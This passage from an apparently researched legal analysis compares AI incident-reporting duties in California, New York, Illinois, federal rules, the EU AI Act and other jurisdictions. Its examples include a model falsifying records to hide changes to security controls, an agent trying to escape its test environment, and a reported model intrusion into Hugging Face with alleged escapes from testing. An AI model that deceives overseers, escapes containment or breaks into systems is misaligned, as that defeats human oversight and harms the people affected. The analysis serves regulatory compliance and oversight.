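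The narrow scope means developers don't have to report trivial malfunctions. It also excludes most near misses, which were the clearest warnings before the TWA crash and the Three Mile Island accident. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but only if they are critical safety incidents.

### When the clocks start

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test.

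New York nearly adopted California's version of the reporting duty. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators secured a shorter deadline and a duty to report before it is certain that an incident has taken place.

This hypothetical case shows how far apart the deadlines can be. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer's monitoring system flags odd behavior by a model that writes code inside the company. By 2 p.m. on Tuesday, engineers have logs that give them good reason to believe the model falsified records to hide its changes to security controls. A review panel meets on Monday, March 8, and concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

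Illinois's deadline is 2 p.m. on Friday, March 5, three days before the panel meets. New York's deadline is the same if the clock runs from whichever trigger comes first. The reasonable-belief test would be pointless if the word "or" let a company wait for a formal determination, though a company might argue that it does. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* also advises developers not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. In California, the report is due on March 17 if the day the developer had the logs counts as the date of discovery, or March 23 if the day of the panel's decision does.

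The reasonable-belief test depends on facts the developer has learned, so a developer cannot delay the reporting deadline by declining to draw a conclusion from its logs. But neither this test nor California's rule sets a deadline for reviewing the logs.

When a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, all three states require it to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, this notice does not replace the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). The other two statutes do not address this directly, so a developer there would be wise to send both.

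The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, these are events in which some harm has already occurred. If a developer sees that its model is about to injure someone for the first time, the rule may not require it to warn anyone, although other laws might.

### What goes into a report and who can read it

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. New York and Illinois use the same four items. The statutes do not require the model's name, the instructions it received, its logs, the cause of the incident or the planned remedy.

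Such a short form suits a first notice because a developer can complete it within 72 hours. But the laws do not require a follow-up, only providing that a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must follow their initial phone call with a written account of the cause and the correction. An AI office that receives only the short form will know that an incident happened but may not learn how to prevent a similar one elsewhere.

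The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The public will see only anonymized, aggregated information in annual reports, which begin on January 1, 2027 in California, on January 1, 2028 in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois. These reports may have to be vague, because anonymity is hard to protect among so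 few developers.

The confidentiality provisions in New York and Illinois appear to contain drafting errors. New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) exempts assessments of internal use submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. In Illinois, the exemption for employees' reports refers to Section 30 of the act, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably follow the evident intention, since New York's act separately requires a confidential channel for the assessments, but legislators could easily correct both references.

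Confidentiality is the only protection the three laws give developers that report. None of them has a safe harbor, so a developer that reports promptly can still face penalties or lawsuits over the underlying event.

### New York's office and its powers

New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its portal on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers must register there by January 1, 2027. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was the office's first full-time hire and that more staff will follow.

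To register, a large developer files a disclosure statement listing its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

Large developers also pay DIGIT's costs in proportionate shares. This funding grows with the office's workload, which should help with the problem of agencies lacking the money to review what they receive. A new center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

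DIGIT's power to make rules may matter more than its portal. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore require the follow-up report that the statute omits. Its authority to require reports of near misses is less clear, because its rules must implement the act, and the act defines a critical safety incident. Developers would have grounds to challenge such a rule.

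California has no comparable power. Starting by January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend each year which models and developers the law should cover, but only the legislature can adopt these recommendations. They do not address the list of reportable incidents.

### What New York's amendment removed

Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law. The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 repealed and replaced the original provisions.

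The most significant provision removed from the act was a ban on releasing dangerous models. The first version, preserved by the legal publisher CounselStack, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act requires developers to describe and manage catastrophic risks but has no equivalent ban.

The amendment also narrowed the list of reportable events. The first version covered "safety incidents", including the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model, according to National Law Review. It also covered a model acting without a user's request. These events had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. A developer that discovered the theft of a dangerous model's weights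 would probably have had to tell the state within 72 hours, but it may not have to report the theft under the amended act.

Amendments to New York's act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The first version also included protection against retaliation for employees who report dangers, according to the National Law Review, but the amended act does not.

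The 72-hour reporting deadline remains, but it now applies to a much smaller set of events. New York's law is therefore now a version of California's with a shorter deadline, without the features that had made it broader. In exchange, New York gained a specialist office that can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. This duty matters because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, for example to write the software that trains or monitors other models.

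By default, summaries are due every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to a different schedule. The National Law Review notes that New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due on April 30.

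The statutes don't specify what a summary must contain. They require a summary of "any assessment", but that wording alone doesn't oblige a developer to carry out an assessment or use a particular method. In California and New York, however, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Summaries should therefore be more informative when the framework is detailed, and a developer with a vague framework could comply while reporting very little.

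### Illinois's audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, adds outside checks on whether companies do what they have promised. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, incident reporting and registration begin on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Some news reports mention only the 2027 date. The law sets no separate start date for submitting internal-use summaries, so that duty appears to begin in 2027, before Illinois requires the framework the summaries should be based on.

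The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and evaluate internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

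The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the auditor has no explicit duty to check whether the developer reported every incident. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must check whether the company followed its framework. A thorough auditor could ask to see the cases that staff investigated and decided not to report, which would be a useful check on judgments that otherwise stay inside the company.

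### Protection for employees who speak up

Developers decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, so their employees may be the only people who can reveal a wrong decision. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of these incidents. An engineer outside that group may have to rely on general whistleblower law. California's legislators also removed contractors from the protections before passing SB 53.

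A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from disclosing information, or retaliate against the employee for disclosing it, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. In Illinois, the employee can also report to the emergency management agency.

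Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must give each person who makes a disclosure monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. They need not share a disclosure with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing.

California's protections are stronger in court than Illinois's. An employee who sues in California must show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Illinois's act does not include these provisions.

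The employment chapter of SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Its definition covers foundation models below the computing threshold, and unauthorized access to weights that causes only property damage. The broader definition affects which employees count as covered, but does not expand what the developer must report.

### Penalties

Only each state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, and only large frontier developers can owe them. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law in all three states but faces no fine under these provisions.

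California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, the minimum for this group. The fines alone are unlikely to change the behavior of a company with billions in revenue, though a public lawsuit accusing it of hiding a dangerous incident might.

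A developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework or for making a materially false statement about its risks, so one mishandled incident could lead to more than one violation. In New York and Illinois, failing to register can cost a further $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect.

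### Federal duties that can apply to AI events

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material and, if so, file a public report within four business days of that decision. The report describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but can omit technical details that would hamper the response. The US attorney general can permit a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

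The securities rule covers unauthorized events on or through a company's information systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. The theft of a frontier model's weights would fit this definition, and would probably be material to a company whose main product is the model. A public company might therefore have to disclose to investors a theft that it need not report to any of the three states. If the company's AI agent broke into another company's server, the rule would more naturally apply to the victim, because the victim's systems and information were endangered. The rule does not apply to privately held developers.

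The other federal duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require covered companies to report a covered cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company fails to report, CISA can request the information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

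These duties apply only once a final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026, so companies should check the rule's current status with the agency. The proposal covered most companies above small-business size in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, and would probably cover the large AI developers. It focused on substantial cyber incidents, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a disruption of operations.

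Neither federal rule covers an agent that sends a false tip to the police or submits unwanted government forms without compromising a computer system. The crash and device reporting rules still apply to an AI system that is part of a car or a medical device.

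## What do the European Union and other jurisdictions require?

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It is in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching it since August 2, 2026. Article 73 applies to companies that supply AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. It formally began to apply on the same day, but legislators postponed the rules it depends on, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

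| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Receiver | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Set by national law; generally the same maximum where the AI Office supervises |
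| Start date | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Formally August 2, 2026; the high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Both articles define a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the definition has no counterpart to California's concept of catastrophic risk.

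### Article 55: the most capable models

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024), the provider of a general-purpose AI model that poses systemic risk must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so some developers have to report in the EU but not in those states.

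The duty began in August 2025, but the EU AI Act's *Article 113* delayed the power to fine model providers by a year. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

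The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned model security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Insiders can also write to the office anonymously about unreported incidents, and companies that build products on a developer's model can file formal complaints about them. Members of the public cannot use the general complaints tool to report that a developer concealed an incident, because the tool does not cover model providers' duties.

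It is less clear whether Article 55 covers incidents inside a laboratory. The act defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, whereas Article 55 regulates models. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model in an internal test, even if the model escapes the test and damages someone else's property. The counterargument is that a test that reaches real systems becomes a real-world test, whatever the developer intended. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the July 2026 intrusion by an OpenAI model into the AI company Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

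### Article 73: high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national body that checks products already on sale. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

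The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (one that affects people in several member states), 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. Within these limits, it must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

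The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when the rules apply and who receives reports. It postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities.

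The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the act. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system has that legal status, so Article 73 seems not to apply to any system yet. This isn't explicit in the regulation, and a cautious provider might report a death anyway.

Some systems may be exempt from the duty for much longer. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market at the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterward. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and keeps its design unchanged might therefore never have to report under Article 73.

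The regulation also made the AI Office the recipient of reports about many systems whose provider developed the underlying model. A frontier developer that sells a hiring tool based on its own model will report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. An unrelated company that builds a hiring tool on the same model will normally report to the national authority. National authorities generally remain responsible for some categories, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and regulated products, even when the provider developed the model.

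The AI Office can fine providers of the systems it oversees for breaching any applicable part of the act. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores a binding decision. For other systems, each member state sets the penalty for failing to report.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define "undue delay". The European Commission (2025) published a more precise set of commitments in the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Developers can choose whether to sign it. Signatories commit to sending an initial report within these periods, except in exceptional circumstances:

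| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, which may be well after the incident. The deadline is longer for deaths than for cybersecurity breaches, probably because a breach can spread while the developer investigates and because a model's part in a death can take longer to establish.

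The five-day category, unlike the US state laws, covers the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. The Code defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. Unauthorized access alone could therefore count if the breach is serious.

But a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition, and under the Code's glossary, the act's definition prevails in any conflict with the Code. A developer could therefore argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it causes one of those outcomes, such as serious harm to property. It is uncertain whether the company's own loss would qualify as harm to property. A developer that wants to follow the Code should still report the theft within five days, because the Code sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

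Signatories provide much more information than the US states require. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer can mark information it does not yet have as missing. It must later add related patterns from its monitoring and a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed.

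While an incident remains unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks.

Suppose a developer learns on Wednesday, March 3, 2027 that its model was involved in a serious breach of another company's network. The initial report is due by Monday, March 8. If the developer files it that day, an update is due by April 5. If the developer resolves the incident on April 19, the final report is due by June 18. For the same incident, California would require at most one short report.

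The Code doesn't require separate reports for near misses. The report on a later serious incident should include data about any near misses reasonably connected to it. An authority may therefore learn about a series of near misses only after someone has been harmed.

Signatories also commit to looking beyond their own systems for evidence of incidents, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. The US state laws have no such requirement. Signatories keep records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

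### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. The act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard (an official European technical standard) is available. But the 2026 regulation makes clear that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory broke the law. If a signatory missed the five-day deadline, the office could use that as evidence of undue delay, but it would have to base any fine on Article 55 itself.

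The practical benefit of signing the Code is simpler supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other providers must show by other means that they comply, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and model access. A developer that does not sign may therefore still have to explain why it reports incidents later than the Code allows.

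The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment on incident reporting. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A signatory can withdraw at any time but would still have to report under Article 55.

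### When a model "indirectly" causes harm

An AI system can indirectly lead to harm even if a person makes the final decision, because the system's output can contribute to that decision. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical case and harms the patient.

Under the Code, a developer must also report if it establishes that its model led to the harm, or if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. Evidence that a patient's doctor had an AI product on the office computer would not meet this test, but a record showing that the doctor consulted it about the patient and followed an incorrect recommendation probably would be enough.

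Neither the act nor the Code specifies how remote a cause can be. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a convincing email, a hospital employee opens it, malicious software shuts down the hospital's network, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. The model contributed to the death, but the criminal could perhaps have written a similar email without it. California would exclude a catastrophic risk to which the model did not materially contribute, but the EU's definition has no such exclusion. A sensible test would be whether the model's output made a real difference to the outcome. If the model had also found the hospital's weak point and written the malicious software, the case for reporting would be much stronger.

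The broad wording prevents a company from avoiding the reporting duty merely because a human approved the model's advice. But it could produce many reports of incidents only weakly connected to the model, especially for models with hundreds of millions of users.

### The Commission's guidance

The act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on September 26, 2025 and took comments until November 7. The guidance still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. It explains the definitions with examples and describes how Article 73 relates to other reporting laws, but providers cannot be sure the final version will keep the examples.

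The draft also does not cover Article 55, according to the law firm commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (Freshfields, 2025). Model developers can use the draft's interpretation of the shared definition, but it does not explain how to meet their own duty. The Commission published a separate template for them on November 4, 2025. The template follows the Code's list of information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

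### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

The EU is unusual in placing a binding reporting duty on model developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries and territories that have no frontier developer of their own, including Brazil, Britain, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. It reviews laws, guidance, strategies and legislative proposals published by July 30, 2026, and records where rules are absent as well as where they exist.

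The dataset has 105 records on incident reporting, of which 27 are provisions and 78 are confirmed absences. There are far more absences than jurisdictions, so many absences must refer to individual laws or policy documents without a reporting rule, and their share of the records does not show how many jurisdictions lack one. Some of the 27 provisions are not legal duties, because the study includes guidance and proposals. Across the four areas it covered (incident reporting, risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions), only 22% of provisions were in binding law.

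Where reporting duties exist, they mostly come from older rules for other industries and apply to the companies that use AI. For example, a bank might have to tell its financial supervisor about a serious failure of an AI system, while the developer of the underlying model has no duty to tell anyone. The supervisor may therefore not know that the same model had failed elsewhere. An advantage of this arrangement is that the agencies and reporting channels already exist.

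Schwab and colleagues counted only reporting rules that covered harm severe enough to meet the OECD's definition of a serious incident, so their figures leave out any systems that collect only near misses. They excluded defense and national security. They also cite a comparison of California's law with the AI Act that identified three gaps: no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. They found the same gaps across their own sample.

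A second survey, with a different sample, also found that reporting was weak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries as of August 31, 2026. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey measured how prepared governments were, so a country could score well without imposing a legal duty on developers.

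### China and South Korea

China's reporting duties cover illegal content, illegal use and cybersecurity incidents. Under Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the problem (including by further training the model) and report to the authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover models that a company is only testing internally.

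China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. Network operators must report incidents above a set level of severity, generally within four hours, or within one hour if critical information infrastructure is involved. These are among the shortest deadlines anywhere, but the duty to report depends on damage to networks, systems or data. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the company would probably have to report the damage, whether or not it knew that an AI agent was responsible.

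South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires operators of AI systems above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to assess and reduce risks and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But the article sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents, so an operator could comply by describing its monitoring system without notifying the ministry of each one.

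## When does a voluntary or expected rule become binding?

A rule about AI incidents may be in force, enacted with a later start date, proposed, or voluntary. The risk of ignoring it depends on its status.

| Status | Example on December 5, 2026 | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's duty to report critical safety incidents | Breaking the law, with fines for large developers |
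| Enacted, with a later start date | New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | No penalty yet, but too little time to prepare |
| Proposed | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | No penalty, but a late start if it passes |
| Voluntary | The federal practices on control incidents | No direct penalty, but possible trouble under other laws, contracts or insurance policies |

CIRCIA, the federal critical-infrastructure law, falls between "enacted" and "proposed" because it still depends on a final rule from CISA.

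Preparing for a rule is different from being bound by it. A developer whose model operates in New York owes the state no reports until January 2027, but it should decide in December 2026 who will file a report within 72 hours. Developers that confuse the two can treat a future rule as already binding or delay preparing until it takes effect.

The federal practices of October 16, 2026 are voluntary, but one of them, according to National Law Review, is to meet all applicable legal reporting obligations. A compliance team that treats the whole document as optional could overlook those obligations.

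Developers can also present a voluntary report as a required one. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment, a network filter stops it, and the developer reports this near miss to California on the official form. The developer must explain on the form why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and has no good answer. The state must spend time reviewing the report. The developer may also lose some confidentiality, because the statute's exemption from public-records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy, covers reports of critical safety incidents and may not cover anything else. The developer would do better to send the report to NIST and the NSA, which invite voluntary reports of near misses, and to label it as voluntary.

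### A developer's own framework

California's penalty provision applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's act has the same provision. Each state's attorney general can therefore enforce commitments in a developer's framework that no law required it to make.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to tell NIST about every control incident within 10 days. No federal law requires this notice, but if the company takes 30 days, California can sue it for breaking its framework. If the company promises only to "take federal guidance into account", California would have almost nothing to enforce.

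Under the California statute, which AGORA reproduces, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer may well mention federal guidance there, such as the October practices, so it should check whether it is describing them as background or promising to follow them. It can change the framework later, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

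### Federal guidance that a state accepts

California and New York can let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by regulation. The designated document must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the state's reporting rules by following that document. Once it has done so, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law.

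Voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in this way, even where it goes beyond the state's own requirements. California does not require developers to report near misses, but if the designated guidance did, a developer that had opted in and failed to report one would violate California law. It is less clear that the state could fine the developer, because the penalty provision covers failure to report an incident "as required by" the reporting section and does not mention federal guidance. The developer can also withdraw its declaration.

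New York's version works in much the same way, but developers that use it must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher. New York would therefore keep receiving reports even if a federal system replaced its own rules.

Neither state appears to have designated a federal text yet. The October practices would be a poor candidate because they leave mandatory reports to existing law and make further reports to NIST and the NSA voluntary, which is hard to call equivalent to a 72-hour duty. A federal reporting statute would be a better candidate.

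### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system may sue its developer for negligence. They must generally show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts may use official guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company may have had good reason to depart from the guidance, or may have followed it and still been careless.

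Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, expect the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They also expect the federal definitions of a control incident and a near-miss to shape discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. The document was seven weeks old in early December, and they cite no court that has used it.

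The practices would probably count most against organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, because NIST, NSA and CISA address the practices mainly to them. The agencies also expect new technical solutions to change the details, so a developer that replaced a recommended control with a better one would have a reasonable defense, especially if it had recorded its reasons at the time.

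Police departments face a similar problem. In *Navigating the shift toward 'generally accepted police practices' in litigation*, Donchig writes that lawyers increasingly judge officers against these practices, and warns that a department invites the argument that any departure from a guideline is unlawful if it blurs the line between best practice and law. An AI developer would take the same risk if its internal policies described all ten federal practices as legal requirements.

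The state AI laws don't replace negligence claims. New York's act gives private parties no right to sue for violations of the act, but preserves their rights under other laws. It also leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### Rules, contracts and insurance policies

A regulator can make guidance compulsory by citing it in a rule. George Mason University researchers studied 292 US policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025 and found that 87% of the obligations to withstand attacks or failures relied on outside technical standards, according to Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026). Most of the references were to general IT catalogs, such as one from NIST.

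MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to add AI to SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. If it does, a contract that requires a supplier to follow the current version could cover AI incidents without being amended, while a contract that names a particular edition would need an amendment.

Companies can also write reporting duties into contracts. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a hospital's contract requires its AI supplier to report any control incident within 48 hours, the supplier must notify the hospital even if no state requires a report. If the supplier fails to do so, the hospital may be able to claim damages or end the contract.

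Insurance terms can be stricter than the law on negligence. In Attleys Roofing v QBE, a 2026 English High Court case, the policy covered work with a naked flame only if the contractor took "reasonable precautions", eight of which it listed. Under a conventional clause of this kind, an insurer can usually refuse to pay only if the policyholder was reckless. The court held that even an innocent failure to take a listed precaution would breach this policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Burned By The Small Print* (2026).

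An AI insurer could copy the October practices into a policy in the same way. If it made log retention a condition of cover, a developer with missing logs might lose its cover, even if no law required it to keep them. US courts need not follow the English ruling, but developers should still check whether a policy requires reasonable efforts or makes each precaution a condition of cover.

A company that signs such a contract may still fail to comply. In a 2025 survey that Help Net Security cites, 69% of defense contractors claimed to meet a NIST security standard, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. A customer or insurer that relies on these practices should ask for evidence as well as a signed statement.

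### Promises to the public

A company can also create legal risk by describing its precautions publicly. Consumer protection law can penalize a deceptive claim about a safeguard even if no law required the safeguard.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this argument when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The lawsuit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on its public nuisance law, which does not require a broken promise.

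Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The state's claims are allegations, and the case is at an early stage.

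SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Under either law, a specific claim is easier to disprove than a general one. For example, staffing records could disprove "an engineer watches every test", but "we take testing seriously" would be hard to disprove.

### The White House Accord

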